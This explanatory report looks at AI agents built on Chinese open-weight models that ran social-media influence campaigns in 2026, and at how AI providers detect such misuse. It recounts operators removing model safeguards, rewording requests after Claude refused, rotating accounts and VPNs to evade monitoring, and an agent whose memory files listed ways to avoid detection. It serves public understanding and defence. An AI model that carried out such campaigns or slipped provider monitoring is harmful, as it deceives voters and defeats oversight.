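# Chinese open-weight models in the AI-agent influence campaigns reported in September 2026

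## What did The New York Times report, and what is an open-weight model?

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had used AI agents to run influence operations on social media, and that freely downloadable Chinese models powered those agents. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as operating a website, with little human input. Propagandists had already used AI to write posts and make pictures. The reporters, Sheera Frenkel, Eli Tan and Dustin Volz, described software that also opened the accounts, posted from them and coordinated their messages.

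### The report and its sources

The Turkish news agency Anadolu summarised the story the next day in a piece that The Express Tribune ran as *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). According to the piece, the operators deployed hundreds of agents, which set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents then posted about politics and current events from these accounts and coordinated what the accounts said and how they interacted. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese operations to state-backed groups, and the two Israeli campaigns to private firms. One of these firms, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, says it was running a defensive experiment.

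Most of this comes from US officials whom the newspaper did not name. Two outside experts discuss the trend under their own names. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects agent-led campaigns to become more common, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution comments on the appeal of open models. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirms that his company used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in its campaign. The attribution of other campaigns to Tehran and Beijing, and the claim that their agents also ran on Chinese models, are for now official assertions.

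Accounts of the report differ on how much the agents did alone. According to The Express Tribune, officials and researchers called this one of the first known cases in which agents powered by Chinese models handled "nearly the entire process" of an influence campaign. The Jerusalem Post says the agents handled every stage. Daniel Adelson of the Israeli site Ynet goes further in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* (2026), describing fully autonomous campaigns that no longer need a human operator in the background. The Express Tribune's more cautious wording is better, because somebody had to choose the targets and start the agents. "One of the first" also applies only to agents on Chinese models, which leaves open whether others had done the same with different models.

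Accounts also differ on the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or block its outputs. Adelson writes that the operators removed them. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan makes a narrower claim in *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* (2026), where officials say that operators had disabled the protections in a number of cases. Al Bayan also reports that security researchers called the campaigns relatively primitive, and Anadolu uses the word "crude". The researchers were worried about how such campaigns might develop, since people with public tools had automated work that used to require a staff.

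### What model weights are

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building an answer one token at a time. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside that calculation. Developers set them by training the model on enormous amounts of text, while an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and refuses some of them.

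An **open-weight model** is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model. The developer of a **closed model** keeps this file, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a host it has authorised. One company may release both kinds. Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max to itself, as Stan (2026) reported on 16 November in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, but published those of a smaller related model less than three weeks later.

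The press and developers often call open-weight models "open-source". When DeepSeek (2026) announced its V4 models in April, in *DeepSeek V4 Preview Release*, it described them as "open-sourced" and a few lines later linked to "Open Weights". "Open weights" is the accurate label. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text its programmers wrote, under a licence that lets anyone study, change and share it. A model's weights aren't written by programmers, and reading them doesn't reveal how the model was made. That would also require the training data and training code, which few developers of large models release. The American chipmaker Nvidia comes closer than most. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, part of their regular survey of open models, that Nvidia publishes the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models.

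Licences also differ. DeepSeek uses the MIT License, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use, while Brand and Lambert see other developers' licences becoming more bespoke and restrictive. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) singles out the licence of one Qwen model as the part that matters under the European Union's AI Act. A licence probably does little to stop someone who is already running fake accounts in breach of every platform's rules.

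### APIs, self-hosting and agents

Most software that uses AI sends text over the internet to a company that runs a model and gets text back, instead of containing a model itself. It does this through an **API** (application programming interface). The customer opens an account, receives a secret key that identifies it, and pays by the token. Stan gives the price of Qwen4-Max as $1.50 per million input tokens. Switching models can be as simple as changing one word. DeepSeek, for example, told existing customers to keep the same address in their software and replace only the model's name.

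**Self-hosting** means running a downloaded model on hardware that the user owns or rents. The main hurdle is memory. A model with *N* weights, each stored in *b* bits, takes up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. Alibaba's newest open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has 35 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they fill 70 gigabytes, which is too much for a home computer. Rounding every weight to 4 bits, called quantisation, reduces this to 17.5 gigabytes but costs some accuracy. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times could therefore report in a headline that the model runs on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the kind people buy for games (*阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑*, 2026). The model also uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, which keeps it fast.

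Larger models need more memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 276 gigabytes, which would require a dozen such graphics cards, not counting working memory. A hobbyist would struggle to run a model this size, but a company or a state agency can buy or rent the machines without much trouble, and the software for running models is free. In October DeepSeek also published the system it uses to run its own models, which Brand and Lambert think is likely far more efficient for those models than the existing free tools.

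An agent is software built around the model. The model only produces text, so it cannot click on anything itself. The agent program gives it a goal, a list of available actions (open this page, fill in that form, publish this comment) and a record of what has happened so far. The model names the next action in its output. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the goal is met or something breaks. Franzen points out that an agent may process far more old text than new, because the same instructions and history are sent again at every step.

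An agent program and the model it uses are separate parts, and an operator can replace one while keeping the other. For example, DeepSeek advertises that its V4 models work with Claude Code, an agent program made by the American company Anthropic. An operator can likewise switch a program that manages social media accounts from a company's API to a model running on the operator's own computer.

### One request, two paths

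Suppose an agent runs an account posing as a retired teacher in Chicago, and its next step is to reply to a senator's post.

If the agent relies on a company's API, the program sends the goal, the invented biography, the senator's post and the record of earlier steps to the company's servers. The company's software checks the API key and bills the account. A filter may scan the text before it reaches the model. The model then produces either a reply or a refusal, which another filter may scan. The servers send the answer back to the agent program, which publishes it on X.

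The company can read everything in that exchange, including the instruction to pose as a teacher, any other biographies from the same customer, the payment details and the network address. Internet carriers can see little more than that encrypted traffic is flowing. X receives the finished comment and can study how the account behaves, but it never receives the instructions. **API-level monitoring** is a provider's inspection of requests, outputs and accounts on its own service to find and stop misuse. It has caught Iranian users before. OpenAI has said that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent journalists, one of whom is the subject of Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*.

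When an operator hosts the model itself, the same bundle of text passes between programs on machines the operator controls. It doesn't go through a developer's servers, and the developer has no account to suspend. If the operator rents the hardware, the rental company knows who its customer is and can measure how heavily the machines are used, but it doesn't receive the requests as an API provider would. X receives the same data as it would if the operator used a developer's API.

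Self-hosting also changes the safeguards. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes how developers layer protections across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that one layer can catch what another misses. When someone else hosts the model, the developer no longer controls its deployment or monitoring. Only the training in the weights remains, and whoever holds the weights can train them further. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, says that once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can contain it, and others can adapt it to get around its safeguards. The 2026 edition of the safety report also finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*.

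DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access through an API, which the news coverage mostly overlooks. A person can therefore use an open-weight model without hosting it, and DeepSeek can then see the requests, just as OpenAI sees those sent to ChatGPT. So a campaign's use of an open-weight model doesn't mean that nobody could monitor it. The officials' remark about disabled safeguards suggests self-hosting, since altering a model usually requires a copy of it, but people also get around hosted models' safeguards with cleverly worded requests. It is reasonable to infer that Iran's or China's operators ran the models on their own machines, but this is unconfirmed.

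### The Chinese developers

Four names come up most often.

- **DeepSeek** makes the only model that the coverage ties to a particular campaign. Its latest open-weight release is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an October update of the 552-billion-weight model.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. On 4 December 2026 it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local deployment.
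- **Moonshot AI** makes the Kimi models. On 20 October Brand and Lambert passed on a rumour that a new version, Kimi K3.1, would appear very soon.
- **Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

The field is wider than these four. In October the top open model on one widely used ranking came from Xiaomi, better known for its phones, and American firms such as Nvidia and Reflection also publish weights. The newest releases are not much of a guide to the campaigns, because the Iranian accounts were active in the first half of 2026, according to Moneycontrol's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), so whatever ran them was older than Qwen4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

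The newspaper's story raises three questions. The first is why an operator would pick these models when closed American ones were evidently available. For example, DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have been using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. The second is how much self-hosting hides, since the fake accounts still have to operate on platforms that others run and police. The third is what follows for the open release of models, given that developers cannot take back weights they have published.

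## What is known about each campaign and the model behind it?

The evidence for what the operators did is uneven. IntelEye has confirmed that it put AI agents in charge of social media accounts. The Iranian campaign probably appears in Meta's records, with exact numbers. The evidence for the Chinese campaign is little more than statements by US officials. The coverage doesn't name the other Israeli company.

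### What Meta had found by August

The best independent evidence comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It published its *Adversarial Threat Report* in August 2026, a month before the newspaper's story. Most of the investigations in the report date from the first half of the year. One chapter covers **coordinated inauthentic behavior**, Meta's term for networks of accounts that use false identities together to mislead people. Meta removes these networks for coordinated deception, regardless of what they post.

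The chapter has case studies of nine networks, with origins in Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine and a few other European countries. It also covers a group of campaigns by the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation. Every network in the chapter used generative AI in some way that Meta could identify, which wasn't true a year earlier. Some uses were simple, such as a fake profile photo, but one Russian network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", whose analysts had AI-generated faces and appeared in AI-generated videos. Operators in Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write articles for their fake news sites. Networks linked to Russia, Iran and companies that sell influence campaigns produced AI video.

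Meta thought that perhaps the most technically significant development was that operators were trying out tools that create and distribute AI content automatically. The Jerusalem Post quotes this passage in its account of the newspaper's investigation, and presents AI as already "embedded within automated systems" that need minimal human intervention. Meta was more cautious, writing that operators were "experimenting" and that their work suggested a transition towards such systems. It also measured human intervention "per unit of output", so people could still pick the targets, invent the personas and write the instructions for a system that then needs almost no attention for each comment.

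Elsewhere in the same report, Meta defines agentic AI as systems that plan, carry out multi-step tasks and adjust to the results by themselves. It says it had not yet seen hostile actors use such systems extensively at scale. This is hard to reconcile with the account of hundreds of agents running nearly all of several campaigns, but both could be true. "Extensively" allows for a few early cases, Meta can't see activity on X or TikTok, and US intelligence agencies may have had access to the operators' computers or messages.

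Someone who sees only the finished comments may also be unable to tell whether simple automation or an agent produced them. An automated program can read each new post on a page, use a model to write a fitting comment and publish it, always in that order. A programmer has fixed these steps, whereas in an agent the model chooses them.

### The Iranian campaign

The New York Times reported that the Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, and Moneycontrol's retelling dates their activity to the first half of 2026. The network posed as American citizens, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026). Al Bayan reports that US officials and security researchers say the Iranian state backed it.

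Meta describes three Iranian networks. One aimed at the United States, and about 79,400 accounts followed its Instagram accounts. It is very likely the campaign in the newspaper's story, an inference that rests mainly on the fact that the accounts in the story pretended to be American. The follower count is weaker evidence, because a second network, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, had about 77,200 Instagram followers, which also fits the newspaper's "nearly 80,000". The third network addressed audiences in Africa and had only a few thousand Instagram followers.

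If the match is right, the campaign was small in number of accounts. Meta removed 4 from Facebook and 31 from Instagram. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and ran political meme accounts under these personas. They posted anti-Republican material and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to work with them. To hide their location, they connected only through proxy or hosting services with addresses in the United States and Canada.

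A Meta spokesperson told Axios, for *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, that the operators had also sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets, but that none of these approaches led to a collaboration. Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". Axios considers the tactics fairly ordinary but the size of the campaign's following notable, since state-backed campaigns have typically attracted little attention. A follower count doesn't measure how many followers were real people or whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

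Meta's description of the Iranian accounts doesn't support the claim about agents. Meta says that AI generated some of the content, and Axios specifies that this included memes, but neither mentions software that opened accounts or decided what to post. Meta did point out automation in other networks. Some of the Ukrainian and Bulgarian operators' accounts, for example, posted identical messages within a very short time, a sign of scripting. That Meta didn't mention automation in the Iranian accounts is therefore evidence against agents, but it is weak evidence because a well-run agent might leave no such signs. Kyle Crichton, the Georgetown researcher, told the newspaper that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", according to The Jerusalem Post.

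Thirty-five accounts do not require hundreds of agents. The newspaper's figure of "hundreds" seems to describe the campaigns together, so the Iranian share could be much lower. The network may also have had accounts on X or TikTok, though Meta mentions a presence on other platforms for the other two Iranian networks but not for this one.

Meta's attribution is also weaker. It found links to "actors in Iran" but doesn't say they worked for the government. Al Bayan's headline credits US intelligence with dismantling the network, whereas Meta says its own investigation found the accounts and that it disrupted them. Meta also told Axios that it had passed information about the operation to US law enforcement, so some of what officials later told Al Bayan could have come from Meta. If so, the newspaper's report and Meta's would not independently confirm each other.

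No public report names the Chinese model that officials say was behind the Iranian campaign. Even if Meta identified the tool that made the memes, the model might still be unknown, because operators can make pictures with one program and run accounts with another.

### The Chinese campaign

The officials claim that this campaign had state backing and used a Chinese model. Public information does not establish its target, dates, number of accounts or following, or the name of the model.

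Meta's report doesn't supply the missing details, because none of the influence operations in it comes from China. (In another chapter, Meta reports acting against two Chinese companies that sold tools for intercepting network traffic.) Meta does publish the Chinese influence networks it finds, and has counted 14 since it began reporting, compared with 41 from Iran and 53 from Russia. The campaign may have run mainly on other platforms, or started too late for the August report. Meta may also have missed it, or removed the accounts without writing about them. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

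IntelEye also used a Chinese model, so using one isn't evidence that the Chinese state was involved. The attribution to Beijing has to be based on whatever else the officials know about the operators.

### IntelEye

The founders of IntelEye used to work for NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. IntelEye's agents operated roughly 1,000 fake accounts that joined the discussion of Israel's 27 October 2026 election, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

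Sources disagree about how IntelEye's agents got the accounts. A US official told the newspaper that the agents had created thousands of accounts to comment on the election. Maor Sellek, the company's co-founder, says that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to the agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents then left comments on posts to boost engagement, without much success. Adelson, the Ynet reporter, writes in a summary of the story that the agents took control of a thousand accounts.

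An official who had seen signs of the 10,000 purchased accounts could fairly speak of "thousands", even if most of them were dead. The purchase is harder to reconcile with officials' statement that creating accounts was one of the stages agents had taken over. Creating a fake account means getting past the platform's sign-up checks. If Sellek is right, the accounts were bought, so agents did not have to do this in the only campaign whose operator has described it publicly.

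Such accounts are sold in an established market. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes their makers were probably storing them to use later as aged accounts. It also thinks a pro-Russian network in France and Spain got some of its profiles from account farms. Sellek's version is therefore plausible, but he has an interest in making the operation look small and ineffective, and no outside count of the accounts has confirmed or refuted it.

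Sellek denies that this was an influence operation. He told the newspaper that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and described the work with DeepSeek as defensive research into how people could misuse "models with insufficient safeguards" and how to detect that misuse better.

Some of the facts fit the research defence. A client who pays for an election campaign usually wants one side to win, but these agents posted on both sides. Live accounts also make for a more realistic test of detection than a simulation. However, an operator who wanted to stir up quarrels or build up accounts for a future customer would also post on both sides. Real users read the comments in the run-up to a real election, and they couldn't know that they were part of a test. A study of whether DeepSeek will write propaganda wouldn't require publishing it. The defence would be stronger with a research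 plan from before the test, a warning to the platforms or a published result, but Sellek's quoted statement mentions none of these.

The company's past work makes "defensive" a less natural description of IntelEye, but it doesn't decide the question either. The Intercept (2024) wrote that the company did "direct, offensive intelligence work" and supported the Israeli government's war effort. At the government's request, it reportedly uncovered information that identified two Palestinian brothers and worked to shut down Hamas propaganda. This work reportedly led to the killing of one brother and a police raid on the other, although accounts of its results conflict. The reporting shows that the company had a government customer and knew about propaganda accounts, but not that anyone ordered the 2026 operation.

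Nobody has said publicly whether IntelEye ran DeepSeek itself. It could have downloaded the weights, bought access through DeepSeek's API or paid another company that hosts the model. Sellek's phrase about insufficient safeguards slightly suggests an unmodified model, but a company could also describe a modified copy this way. He also didn't give the version of DeepSeek in his statement. DeepSeek could answer part of this question by checking its customer records for IntelEye, but it isn't known to have done so.

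### The other Israeli company

The newspaper's fourth campaign came from a second private company in Israel, which the coverage doesn't name. It may be the network with origins in Israel that Meta's report says it removed in the first half of 2026. That network had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts, roughly three times the following of the Iranian network. Meta believes it was a commercial service working for several clients.

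The network's main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and political activists. Around them the operators placed clusters of automated accounts, whose AI-written comments made the main accounts look popular and helped their posts to spread. The operators called this "Mother-Child". They used it in many countries with different messages:

- In France, ahead of the municipal elections of 2026, they attacked candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of the country.
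- In the United Kingdom and Australia, they ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns.
- In Iran and Angola, they spread anti-government messages, and in Togo and Gabon partisan ones.
- In New York, a small cluster of the automated accounts commented on the mayoral race.

This network's 1,044 Instagram accounts are close in number to IntelEye's thousand, but the networks don't otherwise match. IntelEye's accounts commented on an Israeli election, but Israel isn't on Meta's list of targets. Meta doesn't name IntelEye or any other company as the operator of this network.

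In a case that looks similar, Viginum, the French government's service for detecting foreign disinformation, suspects the Israeli firm BlackCore of interfering in France's local elections in March, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). It also suspects BlackCore of meddling in elections in New York and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo. The overlap with Meta's list is striking, so it's reasonable to suspect that Meta and Viginum were looking at the same operation.

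There is much less support for the further step of identifying BlackCore as the newspaper's second company. Israel has several companies that sell this kind of work, and the newspaper's campaign could belong to one that neither Meta nor Viginum has described. No one has publicly confirmed either step.

Meta says that the Israeli network had connected "one AI-platform's API" to its commenting system, but doesn't name the platform or the model. The model may have been an open-weight Chinese one on a hosted service, or a closed American one. If this network was the newspaper's second Israeli campaign, at least part of that campaign was not self-hosted and ran through a provider that could have seen and stopped it.

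### How DeepSeek's name spread

Some retellings named DeepSeek as the model behind all four campaigns, although it had been named only for IntelEye's. Fialkov (2026), in *סוכני AI של דיפסיק*, a summary for the Israeli technology site People and Computers, wrote that Iran, China and the Israeli companies had all moved to autonomous agents built on DeepSeek. This probably happened because officials spoke of Chinese open-weight models in general, IntelEye spoke of DeepSeek, and DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese model. But Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai also publish weights, and any of their models could have powered the Iranian or Chinese agents.

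News reports also differ on which safeguards the operators got around. Adelson describes them as the models' own protections against inventing fake profiles. The Jerusalem Post writes that developers altered the models so that the agents could evade safeguards for verifying users and preventing manipulation, which sound like the defences of Facebook or X. Evading those is a separate task, because a model that will write anything can still fail a platform's check for fake accounts. Officials may have meant either kind of safeguard, or both. An operator can also change a model for ordinary reasons, such as making it write more like an American teenager, without changing its refusals.

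### Since September

The Israeli election has brought more reports of fake accounts, but none adds evidence about the newspaper's four campaigns. *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026), published ten days after the newspaper's story, describes a network that had been promoting Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fictitious accounts, had found more than 100 AI-generated profiles that posed as Israelis and attacked the party's rivals and allies. The network looks similar to IntelEye's, but there is no known link between them, and IntelEye's agents argued both for and against Netanyahu.

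On 26 October, the day before the vote, NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026) reported that Alethea, a company that investigates disinformation, had found the Russian network Doppelganger interfering in elections in Israel, the United States and France. The network had used over 1,000 fake accounts, impersonated leading Israeli and French media, and spread about 150,000 posts in three days. Meta had noted in August that Doppelganger's activity on its platforms no longer targeted Israel, so the network had either resumed targeting Israel there or was doing so on other platforms. Adelson wrote in September that Washington was most afraid of agents being turned on the American midterm elections in November, but the interference Alethea found in American elections came from a Russian operator.

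Israel's security services then opened an inquiry. On 30 October, *Mossad to assist Shin Bet probe into suspected foreign election interference* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported that Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, would help the domestic security service and focus on Qatar. The elections committee said the inquiry had no effect on the final results. Two weeks later, *‘No evidence of foreign interference’ in Israeli election discovered yet* (Swan, 2026) reported that the investigation, which followed allegations by Netanyahu's party, Likud, was continuing.

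An early lack of evidence doesn't mean much here. Ifrah (2026) reported in August, in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*, that Israel had no national policy against influence operations and no authority dedicated to them. In June the State Comptroller had called the country "completely unprepared". FakeReporter attributed most of the campaigns it had found in Israel to Iranian networks, and said nearly a fifth of the disinformation campaigns had got material into the Israeli media as genuine news. An inquiry into foreign interference also might not cover IntelEye, because it is an Israeli company commenting on an Israeli election. No inquiry into IntelEye itself is known.

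### What is documented, asserted and unknown

| Campaign | Documented | Asserted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian | Meta removed 35 accounts aimed at Americans, with about 79,400 Instagram followers. The match with the newspaper's campaign is an inference. | US officials: state backing, AI agents, a Chinese open-weight model | Name of the model, where it ran, how much the agents did |
| Chinese | No network in Meta's August report | US officials: state backing, AI agents, a Chinese open-weight model | Target, dates, size, reach, name of the model |
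| IntelEye | The company confirms using agents and DeepSeek. | A US official: agents created thousands of accounts. Sellek: 10,000 bought, about 1,000 working, for defensive research | Exact dates, reach, any client, version of DeepSeek, where it ran |
| Other Israeli company | Nothing certain. Meta's Israeli network is a possible match. | US officials: a private company, AI agents, a Chinese open-weight model | Name of the company, clients, name of the model, where it ran |

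## How do AI companies catch influence operations on their own models?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about customers they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September, eight days before the newspaper's story, and describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. Two OpenAI reports, from June and August, describe three more. Together, the reports show how API-level monitoring works and how operators evade it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and outsiders can check it only where an operation left traces on public websites and social media.

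### From sign-up to ban

Monitoring starts when someone opens an account. OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. To enforce these rules, providers have to infer a customer's location from clues such as the network address and the phone number used to verify the account, both of which are easy to disguise. The Chinese and Russian operators OpenAI caught and the Iranians Anthropic caught all used VPNs, services that make traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

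Next, the model itself can refuse a request, but it can judge only the text it receives, which consists of the request, the earlier conversation and any attached files. Sometimes that text makes the harmful purpose clear. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and Anthropic says that Claude refused. Other requests look like ordinary work, and if the operator doesn't state their purpose, the model has little evidence of an influence operation. An operator in Kenya, for example, ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to advertise shops.

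Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, can look for patterns that a single conversation wouldn't reveal. They need access to the requests and the outputs, preferably over many sessions. Anthropic says that planning a campaign, choosing its targets and writing its material all produce signals that its systems are trained to detect. It doesn't explain what the signals are, but the cases suggest some. In Bangladesh, one man's program repeatedly asked Claude for the same package: 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Other operators reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

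Agents probably make this kind of detection easier, because they resend their instructions at every step and the provider receives the same incriminating text many times. Anthropic's report describes one agent-run operation that the company found on its own closed American model and links to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK. The operation used a shared agent whose long-term memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, and one operator had it impersonate a real activist in live Telegram conversations.

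When something looks suspicious, human investigators take over. They need the account's history, because one odd request proves little, and they need to compare it with public posts online. If a sentence from a customer's conversation appears on X an hour later, posted by an account posing as a schoolteacher, the investigators can link the customer to that account.

They also look for other accounts with the same owner. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade usage limits and detection. To connect such accounts, a provider has to find something they share, such as a network address, a payment method or a distinctive way of working. Anthropic doesn't say how it connected these 29, though a program named "fake_news_3.py" used all of them.

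The provider then bans the accounts and builds new detection methods around the operator's habits, which are harder to change than a name or a phone number. Finally, it shares indicators, which are details such as web domains, hosting addresses and the names of fake accounts, with social media platforms, other AI companies and sometimes governments. Sharing works only if the recipients search their own records for these details and act on what they find.

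### The Malaysian platform

One of the cases resembles IntelEye's campaign, with a private company, about a thousand fake accounts on X and a product presented as defensive. Anthropic calls the operator GTG-84005 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors who abuse AI).

The operator used Claude to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. It posed as a tool for cyber intelligence and for countering disinformation, but the operator's own documentation called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It had four main parts:

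- A targeting system combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records. It covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and concentrated on divisions over race, religion and royalty.
- A control system managed the X accounts. It "warmed up" each one for a while so that it would look real, regularly renewing its cookies and IP address, before putting it to use.
- A fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", took articles from real Malaysian media, had the model rewrite them several times and published them under invented names. It also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without saying where they came from.
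- Fabricated intelligence dossiers accused an opposition politician and civil society groups of things for which Claude's own research found no corroboration.

Anthropic could see much of this because the operator did the engineering with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The dashboards for running the fake accounts had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. It also saw that the operator was trying to win a contract with the national communications regulator, but found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

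Anthropic couldn't see whether the views were delivered. One dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior government official's account, but they came from the operator's own software, and a company that sells views has an incentive to show high numbers. Anthropic rated the operation's reach as Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. The operation's material was on several platforms, but there was no sign that it had spread to real communities.

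Claude refused some requests, fully or in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same thing.

This is a general weakness of refusals, because most parts of such a platform also have legitimate uses. Political parties sort voters by district, and marketing firms schedule posts and count views. Once the operator stops mentioning defamation, the model may have no good reason to object. But an investigator who can read the earlier, franker request knows what the later one is for. The refusals may therefore have been more useful as evidence for investigators than as a way to stop the operator, although Anthropic says only that its "internal detections" found the account and does not say what triggered them.

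The ban ended the operator's use of that account. The targeting system, dashboards and voter records were the operator's own files, and Anthropic had no way to delete them. The fake accounts were on X, so X would have had to remove them, and Anthropic doesn't say whether X did. The news site needed a language model for its rewriting, but its owner could connect a different one. Anthropic published the operation's domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts so that others could act against what was left.

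The identity of the company is in dispute. Anthropic reported clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and Turkish media reported the accusation the next day, including Bianet in *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026). An Istanbul firm then denied being involved in the operation, knowing of it or approving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* that the accused company blamed a similarity of names. 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) names the firm that issued the denial as "BBS Teknoloji", which differs slightly from the name in Anthropic's report. The public evidence doesn't establish whether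 Anthropic accused the wrong company, the right company is denying it, or the denial came from a firm that Anthropic never meant.

The handover to the authorities has not gone smoothly either. The day after the report came out, the Malaysian regulator, the MCMC, denied any part in the activity, according to Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026). It also began an investigation. In mid-November it was still asking Anthropic for more information, according to The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026). On 23 November, more than ten weeks after the report, the deputy communications minister told parliament that Anthropic had not replied and that the regulator had no new information. Morden (2026), in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, adds that an MP complained of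 hearing the same answer on 11 November. The operator had also tried to sell to the MCMC, which makes it an awkward body to investigate this case.

### Networks from France, Iran and China

The French case, GTG-54002, was a larger publishing business. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, which ran about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic thinks it worked for whoever was paying, because it had no consistent politics and rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. One or more customers may have had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic couldn't identify them and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

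The sites were meant to look like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists. The customer asked Claude to write every article in the same rigid format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. The sites also shared a hosting setup with an identifier that tied them to a single operator account. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

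The Iranian users, GTG-34001, had three accounts, and Anthropic tied each account to a state propaganda institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a branch of the Islamic Propaganda Office based in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They used Claude to write content in six languages, and one campaign attributed false claims to real research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. They also relied on it heavily for planning. Claude produced doctrine manuals, systems of personas, databases of targets and schedules for amplifying messages, work that would otherwise have needed a full office of staff.

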